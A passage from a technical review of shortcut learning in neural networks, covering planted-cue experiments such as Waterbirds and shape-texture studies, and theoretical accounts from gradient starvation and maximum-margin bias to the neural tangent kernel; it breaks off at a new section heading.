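Most of the failures above come from models that nobody would now choose for serious work. The strongest evidence that newer models have outgrown the problem comes from tests with few shortcuts to exploit. A model limited to the shortcuts that BERT used would almost never solve a mathematics problem that has no answer options and whose answer is very hard to guess, so a high score on such problems must come from something else. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* comes close to being such a test for images. GPT-6 Astra reliably passes almost nothing on it without the images, so any success it reliably repeats with them must depend largely on what the images show.

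These tests show what a model can do when no easier method is available. They are weaker evidence of what it does when a cue and the intended rule both lead to the right answer, which is when shortcuts arise. BERT could distinguish subjects from objects, yet it did not use this distinction on HANS.

In 2025, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger found possible shortcut use in much newer models. They tested twelve models on SuperGPQA, a graduate-level multiple-choice test, with and without the questions. When the models answered without reasoning first, three of them, including GPT-5 Mini, did little better with the question than without it, so cues in the options may account for much of their normal score. The gap between the two scores widened noticeably when the same three models reasoned first.

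A model could do well on benchmarks and poorly in real work without relying on shortcuts, because real tasks are often longer and less clearly defined than benchmark questions and can require judgement that the benchmarks do not measure. To show that a shortcut was the cause, researchers would have to change the cue they suspect the model relies on and see whether its output changes.

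## Training experiments with planted cues

In a planted-cue experiment, researchers add a cue to the training examples, choose how often it agrees with the label, and test the trained network on examples where the cue indicates the wrong label. They can also train a second network on the same examples with a weaker cue or none. If only the cue differs, any difference in behaviour beyond the usual variation between runs comes from the cue. A challenge set, by contrast, tests a finished model for a suspected shortcut. That model's training data contained many other correlations, and researchers can seldom retrain it without the suspected one.

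The best-known dataset of this kind is Waterbirds, which Sagawa and colleagues published in 2019. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds, so that in the training set 95% of waterbirds appear over water and 95% of landbirds over land. The task is to classify the bird as a waterbird or a landbird. The two bird types and two backgrounds make four groups, and worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the group with the lowest score. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, trained ordinary image networks from scratch on Waterbirds and got 88.8% accuracy on average but 32.2% on the worst group, below the 50% expected from random guessing. They also tried three methods meant to counter shortcuts, without using information about the backgrounds, and got worst-group accuracies between 28.9% and 32.9%.

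A low worst-group score can also occur because a model favours the more common label, which makes it do badly on the rarer one whatever the background. A clearer sign of a shortcut is a gap in scores between groups that share a label and differ only in the cue.

### Predictivity and availability

Experiments on Waterbirds show that networks use the background, but not why they do so when the bird predicts the label better. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a feature's predictivity, which is how often it gives the right label, from its availability, which is how easily a network can extract it from the input.

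Each of their artificial examples starts as two numbers, *z*<sub>c</sub> for the core feature and *z*<sub>s</sub> for the shortcut. Both tend to be positive when the label is +1 and negative when it is −1, and a feature's predictivity is the probability that its sign matches the label. The team multiplied each number by an amplification factor α, laid it along its own random direction *w* in a 100-dimensional space, and added the results to make the input:

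*x* = α<sub>s</sub>*z*<sub>s</sub>*w*<sub>s</sub> + α<sub>c</sub>*z*<sub>c</sub>*w*<sub>c</sub>

Raising α<sub>s</sub> makes the shortcut a larger part of the input but adds no information about the label, so the best possible classifier does not change its decisions. If a trained network does change its decisions, the cause is the shortcut's greater availability.

Even the best classifier makes some use of the shortcut. With a core feature that is right 90% of the time, a shortcut that is right 85% of the time, and the correlation of 0.6 that the team set between them within each class, it gives the core feature about two and a half times as much weight. Hermann and colleagues therefore measured reliance as how much more closely a classifier's decisions follow the shortcut than the core feature, and defined shortcut bias as the excess over the best classifier:

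bias = reliance(network) − reliance(best classifier)

When both features were right 90% of the time, networks relied more on the more available one. When the shortcut was amplified enough, they relied on it more than on the core feature, even when it was less predictive. In one series, where the shortcut was right 85% of the time and was amplified 64 times as much as the core feature, the bias toward the shortcut grew with the network's depth. Linear networks had little bias, but adding a single nonlinear hidden layer was enough to produce it. The team also derived this difference mathematically.

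The same happened with pictures of a circle and a square whose colours carried the two features. ResNet-18, a standard image network, relied more on the larger shape even when it was less predictive. The team then returned to Waterbirds, kept the bird 99% predictive and varied how predictive the background was. As the background became more predictive, accuracy on images where it conflicted with the bird fell far more than it would have for the best classifier.

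Hermann and colleagues also made the background less available by enlarging the bird, deleting patches of background or removing the background's colour. Accuracy on the conflicting images rose, which suggests that "availability" is more than a name for whatever predictivity fails to explain. They found similar effects in networks pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, so pretraining did not remove the bias.

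### Texture and shape

Texture covers much of an object's surface, which should make it highly available. In 2019, Geirhos and colleagues tested whether networks rely on it by using style-transfer software to make test images that combined one object's shape with another's texture, such as a cat's outline with an elephant's skin. Networks trained on ImageNet mostly classified these images by texture, while people classified them by shape. The team also trained a network on pictures with randomly swapped textures, so that texture no longer predicted the label. This network relied much more on shape, so the training data were at least part of the cause of the reliance on texture.

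Later studies dispute what such images measure. A score that compares a network's reliance on shape with its reliance on texture doesn't show how well it uses either. In *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* (2026), five leading networks named the shape in 35% of trials and the texture in 27%, so they named neither in nearly 40%. People were right 87% of the time when asked for the shape and 56% when asked for the texture. Only the people knew which one to name, but the networks' main problem here was naming neither, rather than naming the texture instead of the shape.

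Two studies from 2025 avoid the forced choice. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* uses pairs of images that arrange the same local pieces differently to depict different objects. A network cannot recognise both objects from the pieces alone, and the 86 networks tested differed in how well they recognised both. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert and colleagues suppressed texture, shape or colour one at a time and measured how much accuracy changed. They concluded that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape, such as short stretches of contour, and not on texture.

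That conclusion partly agrees with a much older one from Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018). In *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, they found that networks capture pieces of an edge and how those pieces relate to one another, but not how the parts of an object fit together. They also found that texture was about as strong a cue as shape.

The largest comparison of networks with people appeared in iScience in September 2026. According to Südostschweiz's *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* (2026), Kato, He and colleagues altered 240 images from 48 everyday categories and showed them to human observers and more than 200 networks. Some images were black silhouettes, others were patches of texture without an outline, and others were filled with many small objects, which kept the inner detail but destroyed the overall outline. No network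 matched the human pattern across all conditions, and the networks consistently did worse than people on the silhouettes.

This is consistent with Burgert and colleagues' findings, because a network that relies on short stretches of contour can still fail to recognise a whole outline. Silhouettes are also unlike the photographs that most networks train on, so some of the gap may come from unfamiliar images rather than a shortcut. "Weak at global shape" fits the combined evidence better than "biased towards texture". Whether texture is a cue depends on the task, as with the water behind a bird.

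### Cues planted in text

Researchers first planted cues in text mostly by adding a fixed word, letter or punctuation mark. In *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024) considered such cues unrealistically simple. They planted subtler ones in Yelp reviews rated from one to five stars, short texts labelled with one of four emotions, and beer reviews rated for palate (how the beer feels in the mouth).

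Their occurrence cues were the word "honestly", any of 15 phrases with a similar meaning, or an opening sentence giving the country or city where the author was writing. For the style cues, a language model rewrote texts in formal or casual language, or in the style of Shakespeare or Hemingway. Only the beer reviews had concept cues. The team added a passage about either the beer's smell or its appearance, or one about its smell that had the same rating as the palate.

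They set the strength of each cue with a number λ between 0 and 1. On Yelp, at λ = 1, they added "honestly" to none of the one-star reviews, 25% of the two-star reviews and so on up to 100% of the five-star reviews. Lower values of λ reduced these rates proportionally. They tested each model on data with the same pattern and on an "anti-test" set with a different pattern, which was the reverse for most cues. The table shows how many points macro F1 fell between the two tests at λ = 1. Macro F1 is a score averaged over the labels that counts both missed and wrongly given labels. The first five rows come from the emotion data and the last two from the beer reviews.

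| Planted cue | BERT | Llama2-7b | Llama3-8b |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Honestly" | 48.1 | 32.0 | 22.9 |
| Phrases similar to "honestly" | 33.7 | 8.4 | 19.1 |
| Country or city | 42.7 | 1.9 | 1.1 |
| Formal or casual style | 49.1 | 35.9 | 31.5 |
| Shakespeare or Hemingway | 45.1 | 31.3 | 36.7 |
| Smell or appearance discussed | 12.8 | 1.0 | 1.9 |
| Smell rated the same as palate | 21.1 | 2.5 | 22.6 |

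Llama3-8b is newer than Llama2-7b and had more and better pretraining data, but it was not always more robust. Its score fell less than Llama2-7b's in five of the 12 combinations of cue and dataset, and more in the other seven. With the formal or casual style on Yelp, its score fell 25 points and Llama2-7b's only 3. Zhou and colleagues suggest that better pretraining may help a model detect subtle features, including those that make good shortcuts. In the terms of Hermann and colleagues, pretraining would then make some cues more available. The experiment doesn't test this explanation, since the two models differ in many ways, and the results are noisy. The largest fall, 56 points for Llama2-13b with "honestly" on Yelp, was not statistically significant, which suggests that it varied a lot between runs.

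The Llama models' scores mostly fell less than BERT's, but they often started lower. With "honestly" as the cue in the emotion data, Llama3-8b scored 71.4 on the normal test and BERT scored 83.4. Fine-tuning may have taught the Llama models less about the training data, including the cue.

BERT's result for countries and cities suggests that pretraining made the shortcut apply to more names. None of the places in the test set appeared in the training set, so BERT could not have memorised a list. It had probably learned to rely on the difference between countries and cities, and it needed knowledge from pretraining to apply that difference to new names.

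Zhou and colleagues also tested three methods designed to resist cues, and none worked against every cue. One of them, A2R, bases its decision on whole sentences that it selects, so it could leave out the sentence about the country or city. Its score fell by about one point or less with that cue, but by more than BERT's when the cue was the style of a Yelp review.

### Generative and discriminative classifiers

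These text models and the usual image networks are discriminative classifiers, which learn P(*y* | *x*), the probability of each label given the input. A generative classifier learns P(*x* | *y*), the probability of the input given each label, and chooses the label with the highest P(*x* | *y*)P(*y*). Li, Kumar and Pathak argued that this helps avoid shortcuts, because a discriminative model can nearly stop learning once a cue separates most of the examples, whereas a generative model has to account for the whole input, including the core features.

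Their results supported the argument. On Waterbirds, the generative classifier raised worst-group accuracy from 32.2% to 79.4% and also raised average accuracy. It did better under changed conditions on four other datasets too. One was CivilComments, a set of online comments labelled toxic or not, in which the cue is the mention of a demographic group. Worst-group accuracy on CivilComments was 61.4%, compared with 53.3% for ordinary training.

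Kasa, Raavi and colleagues at Amazon found the opposite for text in *Generative vs Discriminative?* (2026). They had a language model rewrite sentences from film reviews so that, at the strongest setting, 90% of the positive ones were in Gen Z slang and 90% of the negative ones were in mock-Shakespearean English. Worst-group accuracy was about 27% for BERT and close to zero for a generative classifier built on GPT-2. On CivilComments, the generative classifier also did worse than BERT at all four model sizes.

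The smallest generative model's result is not evidence of a shortcut. It had a worst-group accuracy of zero, an overall accuracy of 88.6% and a weighted F1 of 0.833. A model that called every comment non-toxic would get the same scores without using the demographic cue. The other three sizes scored between 27% and 37% on the worst group, compared with 42% to 45% for BERT, so the disagreement with Li, Kumar and Pathak remains.

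How the teams chose their models may explain part of it. Li, Kumar and Pathak selected models by an accuracy that counts both labels equally, while Kasa and colleagues used weighted F1, which gives more weight to the more common label. Li, Kumar and Pathak's generative classifier had an overall accuracy of 79.8% on CivilComments, against 90.6% for ordinary training, as one would expect if it flagged many more comments as toxic.

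The teams also disagree about artificial data with one core feature, several noise features and a cue that is right 90% of the time. Li, Kumar and Pathak compared two simple linear methods. The generative one gave the cue almost no weight after as few as 16 examples, while the discriminative one needed thousands. Kasa and colleagues objected that the generative method had an advantage because it assumes bell-shaped data. They instead trained two small neural networks of nearly equal size, and the generative one did worse. Modelling the whole input, the supposed advantage of generative methods, meant modelling the noise too, and with many noise features the network's accuracy fell almost to chance.

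Li, Kumar and Pathak had themselves found that the generative method lost its lead when the core feature was noisier, and wrote that neither approach is always better. Their large gain on Waterbirds is still unusual, but the generative network also had a different design and 395 million parameters, compared with 26 million for the smallest discriminative network. Larger discriminative networks did not close the gap, so size is unlikely to explain the gain, but the difference in design could.

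### Cues in reasoning training

Cues in training data can also affect models that write out their reasoning. In *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026) found shortcuts in four of eight popular datasets that test theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe. A hard question might ask where Nathan thinks Emma thinks Jack thinks the beans are. In one of the four datasets, Hi-ToM, a model could answer 99% of the most deeply nested questions by giving the object's location when the first person named in the question leaves.

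They then trained two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 on ExploreToM, another of the four, and tested them on Hi-ToM, a closely related task. They used three methods, which were ordinary fine-tuning on correct answers, reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers, and the same reinforcement learning with written reasoning. All three raised accuracy on ExploreToM to between 93% and 96%, but lowered it on Hi-ToM, even with written reasoning. The 7-billion-parameter model fell from 43.6% before training to between 34.0% and 35.3% on Hi-ToM, and the smaller model fell from 38.5% to between 31.3% and 32.5%.

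Zhong and colleagues attribute the failed transfer to shortcuts, but the cues were already in ExploreToM, and they did not train a matching model with the cues removed. Other differences between ExploreToM and Hi-ToM could also explain the failure. Hi-ToM is also a poor test of transfer, because a model can score about 95% on it with the simple rule. The experiment clearly shows that the training did not transfer, but it is weaker evidence that shortcuts were the reason.

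In *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026) trained small transformers from scratch on arithmetic problems with one written step before the answer. Numbers wrap around to 0 after 96, so 18 − 19 gives 96, and a full example is 2 × 9 − 19 → 18 − 19 → 96. In one run, they replaced a number in the problem with a random one in 1% of examples, and a number in the written step in 10%. This made the written step less reliable than the problem, but it was still easier to use because it leaves one operation to do instead of two.

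The model first calculated the answer from the written step and was right about 90% of the time. With longer training, it switched to calculating directly from the problem, reached about 99% accuracy, and no longer used the written step. In Hermann and colleagues' terms, the model used the more available feature first and the more predictive one later. A preference for available features may therefore sometimes disappear with more training. A five-layer model switched sooner than a three-layer one, whereas in Hermann and colleagues' experiments, depth increased the bias toward available features.

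In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues studied shortcuts in problems of the form (*a* − *b*) × *c* → *d* × *c* → answer, with numbers that wrap round after 37. They treated the values 0, 2 and 19 for *c* as a shortcut, reasoning that the answer is then often 0 whatever *d* is. On such problems, the model more often gave a correct answer after a wrong step, and changing *d* had less effect on its prediction. They concluded that available shortcuts lead models to skip steps.

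Much of this result could occur even if the model skipped no steps. Anything times 0 is 0, so when *c* is 0, a model that follows every step will give the same answer for every *d*. When *c* is 19, a random change to *d* leaves the answer unchanged half the time. Averaged over the three values, such a change leaves the correct answer unchanged in about 52% of cases, compared with 8% for all problems. Only a difference larger than the one between these two rates would be evidence of skipped steps. The rule for *c* = 0 always gives the right answer, so it is not a shortcut. The experiment with noisy steps does not have this problem, so it is better evidence that a model can learn to ignore its own reasoning.

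### The strength of planted cues

Planted cues are often stronger and cleaner than natural ones, and their effects depend heavily on their strength. Zhou and colleagues estimated how much each word contributed to BERT's score for five stars. The average contribution of "honestly" was 1.58 at λ = 1 but 0.53 at λ = 0.8, when a fifth of the five-star reviews no longer contained the word. Kasa and colleagues describe the 90% cue in their artificial data as a deliberate stress test and expect weaker cues to have smaller effects. The 64-fold amplification that Hermann and colleagues used is also extreme. Natural cues also tend to occur many at a time, as the word counts from SNLI showed, and no experimenter has marked them.

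Such experiments can therefore show that a cue can cause a failure, but not how often this happens in practice. Li, Kumar and Pathak's results with ordinary training allow a rough comparison. In CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, few of the men are blond, so gender is a natural cue for hair colour. Average accuracy was 92.4% and worst-group accuracy was 50.5%. For CivilComments, the figures were 90.6% and 53.3%. Both gaps are large, though smaller than the gap on Waterbirds, where the figures were 88.8% and 32.2%. It is harder to say how much of the CelebA and CivilComments gaps is due to the cue, because nobody controlled what else differs between the groups.

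## Why gradient descent learns the cue first: the theory

Networks in planted-cue experiments often rely more on an easily extracted cue than on a more reliable core feature. The arithmetic of training partly explains why, and it is easiest to follow in logistic regression, a model with one weight per input feature and no hidden layers. The model multiplies each feature by its weight and adds the results to get a score called the logit. It predicts +1 if the logit is positive and −1 if it is negative.

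Suppose each example has two features. The core feature equals the label, so it is always right. The cue is either +3 or −3, and its sign matches the label in 95% of examples. Its larger size makes the cue more available without making it more predictive. Training lowers the cross-entropy loss, which for a label *y* and a logit *f* is

log(1 + e<sup>−*yf*</sup>)

The product *yf* is the example's margin, which is positive when the answer is right and grows with the model's confidence in that answer. How strongly an example moves the weights depends on its error signal, 1/(1 + e<sup>*yf*</sup>). The signal is ½ when the logit is 0, close to 0 for a confident right answer and close to 1 for a confident wrong one.

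If both weights start at zero, every example begins with an error signal of ½. Averaged over the data, a first gradient step of size 1 therefore moves the weights to

core: ½ × 1 = 0.5

cue: ½ × 3 × (0.95 − 0.05) = 1.35

The cue's weight is now 2.7 times the core feature's, and its input value is three times as large. When the two conflict, the margin is 0.5 − 3 × 1.35 = −3.55, so the model gives the wrong answer with 97% confidence.

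The rest of training depends on the counterexamples. If the training data had none, every example would have the same two features up to a change of sign, and every step would move the weights in the proportion 1 to 3. A counterexample at test time would then have a negative margin, proportional to 1 − 9, however long training ran.

With 5% counterexamples, the second step already lowers the cue's weight by 0.12 and raises the core feature's by 0.06. This happens because the counterexamples now supply 83% of the total error signal. Each has an error signal of 0.97, while the examples in which cue and core feature agree have a margin of 4.55 and an error signal of only 0.01 each. If training continues with the same step size, the model gets the counterexamples right after about 23 steps, and in the long run it relies almost entirely on the core feature.

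### Gradient starvation

In the version without counterexamples, the error signal falls from 0.5 to about 0.007 after one step, so the network nearly stops learning the core feature. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect gradient starvation. The paper analyses a class with two features, one present in every example and one in only some. Once the network has learned the common feature, the rarer one gets little gradient and the network learns it slowly, even though it would also help.

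Pezeshki and colleagues illustrated the same effect in *Gradient Starvation* (2020) by training a network with one hidden layer of 500 units to separate two classes of points in a plane. When no straight line could separate the classes, the network learned a boundary that used both coordinates. When they shifted the points slightly so that a straight line could separate them, the network learned to use only the horizontal coordinate. Longer training, a different optimiser and several standard methods against overfitting all failed to change this.

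Gradient starvation explains why a network learns a second feature slowly once the first one predicts the labels. It does not explain why shortcuts persist when the training data contains counterexamples, since those examples keep producing a large error signal until the network classifies them correctly.

### Large margins and memorised counterexamples

Cross-entropy loss never reaches zero, so gradient descent keeps enlarging the weights even after the model has classified all the training data correctly. For linear models on data that a linear rule can separate, Soudry and colleagues proved in 2018 that the proportions between the weights still settle, approaching those of the maximum-margin solution. This solution is the smallest set of weights, measured by the sum of their squares, that gives every training example a margin of at least 1. With the two features above and some counterexamples,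 it gives the cue no weight.

Real inputs also contain a great deal that has nothing to do with the label. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, added random noise features to this kind of data and got the opposite result. Call the number of training examples *n*, the number of counterexamples *k*, the number of features *d* and the size of the cue *B*. They proved that, for large enough *n*, the maximum-margin solution very probably depends more on the cue than on the core feature if

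*k* < *n*/10,  *d* ≥ *C*<sub>1</sub>*k* log(3*n*)  and  *B* > *C*<sub>2</sub>√(*d*/*k*)

where *C*<sub>1</sub> and *C*<sub>2</sub> are constants. In words, counterexamples must be scarce, noise features plentiful and the cue large.

The proof depends on which solution has the smallest weights. A cue of size 10 gives an example a margin of 1 with a weight of 0.1, whereas the core feature needs a weight of 1. Using the cue gives counterexamples the wrong sign, but the model can make up for that with the noise, which is nearly unique to each example when there are many dimensions. Suppose the model sets its noise weights by adding up the noise of all the counterexamples, each multiplied by its label. A counterexample's own noise then contributes an amount proportional to *d* to its margin, while the noise of an unrelated example contributes a random amount that grows only with √*d*. With 10,000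 noise features, that is 10,000 against about 100. The model can therefore correct each training counterexample while barely affecting the other examples. New counterexamples have different noise, so the correction doesn't help them, and the model gets at most half of them right.

Puli and colleagues also ran the experiment with 1,000 training examples, 300 features and a cue of size 10 that was right 90% of the time. The model reached 100% training accuracy and a loss of about one billionth, but scored below 40% on test data in which the correlation was reversed. It got about 90% of new examples right when the cue pointed to the correct label and about 30% when it didn't. The model had fewer weights than training examples, so excess parameters cannot explain its reliance on the cue. The tiny training loss also rules out incomplete training as the cause.

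This result describes the end state of training. It also qualifies the lesson of the two-feature case, because counterexamples do not correct a shortcut when memorising them is the easier solution.

If the preference for large margins causes shortcut learning, training for equal margins should reduce it. Puli and colleagues proved that, when there are fewer features than examples, a linear model that gives every training example the same margin must rely on the core feature alone. They then tested four loss functions that penalise margins above a certain level. Depending on the loss, worst-group accuracy rose from 69.1% with ordinary training to 74.5–78.7% on Waterbirds, from 57.5% to 70.3–76.7% on CelebA, and from 60.7% to 65.6–67.8% on CivilComments. They averaged each result over two runs and chose the settings without group information.

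Pezeshki and colleagues had proposed one of the four losses, a penalty on the squared logit, as a remedy for gradient starvation. Puli and colleagues point out that the original explanation relies on an assumption that does not hold in their linear example. The penalty still works there, which they attribute to more equal margins. The gains on real data support their account, but the models still misclassified at least a fifth of the worst group in every case, so it may not be the whole explanation.

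### Simplicity bias

The features in the linear examples differ in size, but features can also differ in the shape of the boundary a network needs to use them. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, defined a feature's complexity as the smallest number of straight pieces in a boundary that gets the best possible accuracy from that feature. A feature that is positive for one class and negative for the other needs one piece. A feature with one class in the middle and the other on both sides needs two, and they call it a 3-slab feature. Longer alternating sequences give 5-slab and 7-slab features.

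Researchers had often credited simplicity bias with helping networks generalise, which makes sense when the simplest function that fits the data is the intended one. Shah and colleagues studied data where any of several features was enough to predict the label. Their theorem concerns a network with one hidden layer and inputs that contain noise and two features, one-piece and 3-slab, each of which predicts the label perfectly. After a fixed number of gradient steps, the network classifies new data almost without error. Its weights on the one-piece feature are then about √*d* times as large as those on the 3-slab feature, where *d* is the number of input dimensions, and the 3-slab weights have hardly moved from their random starting values.

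Puli and colleagues object that such results describe only early training and leave open why the network doesn't learn the other feature later. That objection is fair for the theorem, but the experiments in the theorem's paper went further. In one, every image had a handwritten digit in one half and a photograph in the other, with a zero always paired with a car and a one with a truck. Four standard image networks used only the digits. Swapping in random photographs did not change their answers, although one network reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone.

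In another experiment, the simple feature could give at most 95% accuracy, while each of many 7-slab features could give 100%. The networks could learn the 7-slab features when the simple one was absent, but when it was present they scored between 94.0% and 94.9% on new data, and about 50% once the researchers randomised the simple feature. Their training accuracy was between 98.4% and 99.9%, well above the simple feature's 95% limit, so they must have memorised many of the exceptions. The pattern persisted across a search over learning rates, batch sizes and other settings, and Puli and colleagues later derived it for linear models.

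These results depend on data whose features are obvious. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, note that earlier demonstrations used partly artificial datasets because there was no general definition of a feature. They rigorously define the bias for networks with one hidden layer. The claim that cues are usually the simpler features in natural photographs or text is still a hypothesis, as Shah and colleagues say.

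### Large clusters and the neural tangent kernel

Cues may also have an advantage because most of the training examples contain them. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, studied this with the neural tangent kernel (NTK). For any two inputs, this kernel measures how much a gradient step that changes the network's output on one also changes its output on the other. In extremely wide networks the kernel stays constant during training, which makes the course of learning possible to calculate. The labels can then be split into independent patterns, the kernel's eigenfunctions, each with a number λ, its eigenvalue. With squared-error loss and learning rate η, the share of a pattern that the network has yet to learn after time *t* is

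e<sup>−ηλ*t*</sup>

so patterns with large eigenvalues come first.

Lim and colleagues analysed linear networks trained on data that fall into clusters, such as waterbirds over water and waterbirds over land. Clusters with more examples produce larger eigenvalues. Suppose four clusters have centres at right angles to one another, each at distance 1 from the origin. The cue agrees with the label in two clusters, which hold 47.5% of the examples each, and disagrees in the other two, which hold 2.5% each. If the variance within clusters is 0.1, the eigenvalues are 0.575 for the large clusters and 0.125 for the small ones, so the network learns the pattern of a large cluster 4.6 times as fast as that of a small one.

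A second result concerns the end state. When a cluster's centre is at distance 1, the fully trained network gives its direction a weight of size

π/(*s* + π)

where π is the cluster's share of the data and *s* is the average variance. In the example, this comes to 0.83 for a large cluster and 0.20 for a small one. If the examples in a cluster were all identical, both weights would be 1 and cluster size would affect only the speed of learning. The lasting preference for the common pattern therefore comes from the variation among examples.

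Lim and colleagues used this to challenge the margin-based account. They showed that, as the penalty on the squared logit becomes very strong, the proportions of the weights approach those produced by squared-error loss. Since squared-error loss also favours the large clusters, controlling the margin does not remove the preference. This is compatible with the theorem on equal margins because the data differ. In the data of Puli and colleagues, the core feature equals the label, so a linear model can use it to give every example the same margin. Minimising squared-error loss would give that solution too. With scattered clusters, no linear model can make all the margins equal. Margin control should therefore work best when some feature determines the label cleanly and the network can already extract it.

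The evidence from real networks is weaker than the theory. Lim and colleagues fine-tuned ResNet-18, pretrained on ImageNet, on Waterbirds and CelebA. They measured the availability of a labelling by how closely it matched the kernel's leading eigenfunctions, and found higher availability for a "shortcut label" than for the true label. However, they had constructed the shortcut label by looking at the network's own predictions. For Waterbirds, the label is positive only for images of a waterbird over water, so it mixes the cue with the core feature. The network's predictions matched this label about 83% of the time and the true label about 82%. With cross-entropy loss, the gap in availability on Waterbirds was also smaller than its variation across five runs.

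The result was clearer on pictures of dogs and cats, where fur colour predicted the animal in 95% of the training pictures. A ResNet-18 trained from scratch relied on colour, which was more available than the true label both early and late in training. A ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet, which includes many dogs and cats, relied on the animal, and the true label was more available throughout. Availability therefore depends partly on the starting weights. Pretraining did not remove the preference for the cue on Waterbirds or CelebA, which suggests that it helps when the pretrained network already distinguishes the relevant classes well.

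Availability can also wrongly predict which feature a network will rely on more. When the researchers shrank the birds in Waterbirds and trained from scratch, the network first classified every bird as a landbird, because most of them were, and only later learned to use the background. The availability measure had ranked the background below the true label, but the background had more influence on the network's final answers.

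### A proof for a network that learns its features

Kernel theory with a constant kernel leaves out how networks develop new internal features during training. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) proved a result that includes this in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*. SGD, or stochastic gradient descent, computes each step from a small random batch of examples. In their data, every input is a list of *d* numbers, each +1 or −1. The label is the exclusive or (XOR) of the first two numbers, +1 if they differ and −1 if they are the same, so neither number alone predicts the label. The third number is the cue, which agrees with the label in all but a fraction λ of the examples (λ here is unrelated to the eigenvalues above). The remaining numbers are noise.

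The network has one hidden layer, and training changes both its sets of weights. Learning has three phases:

1. In a very short first phase, each neuron's weight on the cue comes to have the same sign as the neuron's effect on the output.
2. The cue's weights then grow exponentially. The weights for the XOR rule grow at a similar rate, but the constant push that gets them started is smaller by a factor of about √*d*. The cue predicts the label alone, while a neuron has to combine two numbers before XOR is any use to it.
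3. Once the network answers confidently from the cue, most examples have small error signals. The cue's growth slows down, and the growth of the XOR weights nearly stops.

The main theorem covers a training run that would be long enough to learn XOR if the cue were absent. As *d* grows, the network's accuracy at the end of this run approaches 100% on examples where the cue is right and 0% on examples where it is wrong. Every batch contains new examples, so the network cannot memorise the exceptions. The shortcut therefore has a different cause here than in the linear model with noise.

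The theorem holds only if counterexamples become ever rarer as *d* grows, with λ much smaller than 1/log *d*. It also describes a limited amount of training, so it does not show that the network would never learn the rule. For a constant share of counterexamples, LaBonte and Muthukumar give simulations and a calculation for a single idealised neuron. The cue stops growing when the many small error signals from ordinary examples balance the few large ones from counterexamples. That happens at a margin of

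log((1 − λ)/λ)

which is about 2.9 for 5% counterexamples. The same balance point holds in the two-feature logistic regression as long as the core feature's weight is still small. From there, the XOR weights can grow until they overtake the cue's.

In the idealised calculation, overtaking takes much longer as counterexamples become rarer. If the XOR weight starts at 0.01, overtaking takes about three times as long with 1% counterexamples as with 5%, and about 22 times as long with 0.1%. A network may therefore abandon a seemingly permanent shortcut if it is trained for much longer. In a simulation with 100 inputs and 10% counterexamples, the cue still suppressed the XOR rule. With a large enough share of counterexamples, some neurons learned the rule after around 500 steps, while a separate group kept the cue.

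### Noise in the data and in the training

A May 2026 account by Li and colleagues gives randomness a larger role. They first trained a network to separate the handwritten digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, using coloured images in which colour matched the label 90% of the time. The network learned to use colour very quickly, and the digit became the stronger influence only later. Their theory implies that networks first learn the features that account for the most variation in the images, and colour accounted for 25.4% of it, compared with 16.6% for the digit class. Adding random noise to the images made the network rely more on colour, even though the noise carried no information about the label. Smaller batches reduced its reliance on colour.

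To explain this, they borrowed evolutionary game theory, in which strategies with higher payoffs become more common in a population. Each training example is a player, and its strategy is the direction in which its gradient moves the weights. That direction mainly strengthens either a part of the network that detects the core feature or a part that detects the cue. The payoff is the drop in the example's own loss. The population ends up with the cue strategy when each step uses all the data, but it can end up with the core strategy when each step uses a random batch, because some batches happen to contain enough core-strategy examples for that strategy to do well. Noise in the data favours the cue, since the network can lower its loss on the counterexamples by fitting their noise.

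These claims about the end state rest on strong assumptions. Li and colleagues assume that the two parts of the network exist and that the two strategies are orthogonal, and their theorems also limit how far each part has already trained. They offer some evidence for separate parts from a trained network with 32 neurons in its last hidden layer, where three neurons carried the digit and one carried the colour.

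Batch size had a modest measured effect. The network scored 97.1% when trained on all the data at once and 98.1% when trained in batches of 128. A network that followed only colour would score 90%, so both versions mostly used the digit. If every error came from following colour, the full-batch version would have followed it on 29% of the images and the small-batch version on 19%. Small batches also don't always prevent shortcut learning. Shah and colleagues included batch size in their search over settings and still found complete reliance on the simple feature.

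### From small models to transformers

None of these proofs covers transformers. The linear results assume each feature has a fixed size, but in a transformer a feature's size in the activations depends on the embeddings and earlier layers, which change during training. The constant kernel is also a poor description of a transformer trained from scratch, which has to learn most of its features.

The linear theory applies most directly when engineers freeze a pretrained model and train only a new output layer. This is logistic regression on fixed features, and the size of the cue is how strongly the pretrained model represents it. Full fine-tuning changes the features too, but a large network can still memorise the exceptions in a small dataset. MultiNLI contained only 261 counterexamples to BERT's lexical-overlap heuristic, few enough for a network of BERT's size to memorise. The tests on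 HANS don't show whether BERT memorised them, and the theorem can't tell us either because its constants are unspecified.

Pretraining is closer to the XOR setting, since a language model usually sees most of its text only once or a few times. Whether a shortcut lasts should then depend on how common its counterexamples are and how long training continues. The arithmetic transformers of Wang, Alazali and Zhong fit this prediction, since they stopped relying on the noisy written step after longer training. But that is one artificial task, with a cue that failed fairly often. In natural text, a cue may fail much less often, and the core feature may be far harder to learn than the XOR of two numbers.

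## Fine-tuning a pretrained model against training from scratch

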